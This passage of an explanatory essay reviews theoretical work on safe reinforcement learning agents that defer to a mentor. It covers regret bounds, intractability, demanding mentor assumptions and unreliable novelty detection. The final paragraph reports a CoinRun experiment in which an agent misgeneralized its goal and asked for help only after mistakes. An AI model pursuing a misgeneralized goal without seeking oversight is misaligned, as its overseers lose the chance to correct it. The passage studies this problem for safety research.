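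The formulas do not give a usable threshold. Kosoy's final bound contains an unspecified constant. Suppose it is 1, with ten hypotheses, five actions, a ρ of 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that each lose at most nine steps' reward. The bound on regret then falls below 10% only when about 3.5 trillion steps matter, or nearly 11,000 years at ten steps per second. A real agent might do far better than this worst-case bound, but the theory does not show how much better.

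### Objections and replies

One objection to the Bayesian methods is that nobody can compute the agent's beliefs in a realistic environment. Kosoy acknowledges that the analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Cohen and Hutter accept an intractable method to get their guarantee and hope that approximations will preserve it in practice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoided Bayesian inference for this reason, but their algorithm has a similar difficulty. For a million steps, one number per situation and a VC dimension of ten, it might have to weigh up to about 10⁵⁶ policies. The 2025 paper describes its version as computationally intensive and not ready for practical use, though it cites techniques that might avoid listing the policies.

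The assumptions about the mentor are also demanding. In an earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy called a version of them "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" and planned to relax them. The check in Kosoy's algorithm is all or nothing, so if the mentor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking a fatal action, the agent may treat that action as safe and take it routinely. Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect mentor, but their agent is only about as safe as that mentor. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if none exists. None of these models includes a mentor who arrives late or tires of answering.

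*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) requires less demonstration from the human, who only has to label actions as safe or unsafe. The labels still have to be correct, but under the paper's technical assumptions, the agent never takes an unsafe action during training.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain safely. The agent acts only in situations fairly close to ones it already handles well, and stops acting where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee good results if every situation is far from familiar ones. As in Heaven or Hell, the problem is that abstaining reveals nothing about what acting would have done. Abstaining also wouldn't help an arm whose mug is already sliding.

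A third objection is that states a small distance apart can have very different outcomes, as when a single millimetre decides whether a mug falls. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which cancer risk jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a suitable description of the state would place the two sides of the jump far apart, and that the agent need not know this description or the constant L. But it does need accurate distances to its earlier queries. They acknowledge that this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem.

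An experiment with a video game shows how such a measure can fail. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) tested several request rules on an agent trained to play CoinRun, where the goal is to reach a coin. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance, but rules based on its internal state triggered requests only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested the internal state did not represent the coin. If so, a distance computed from that state would be close to zero between two scenes that differed only in the coin's position, and the agent would not ask for help when the coin moved.
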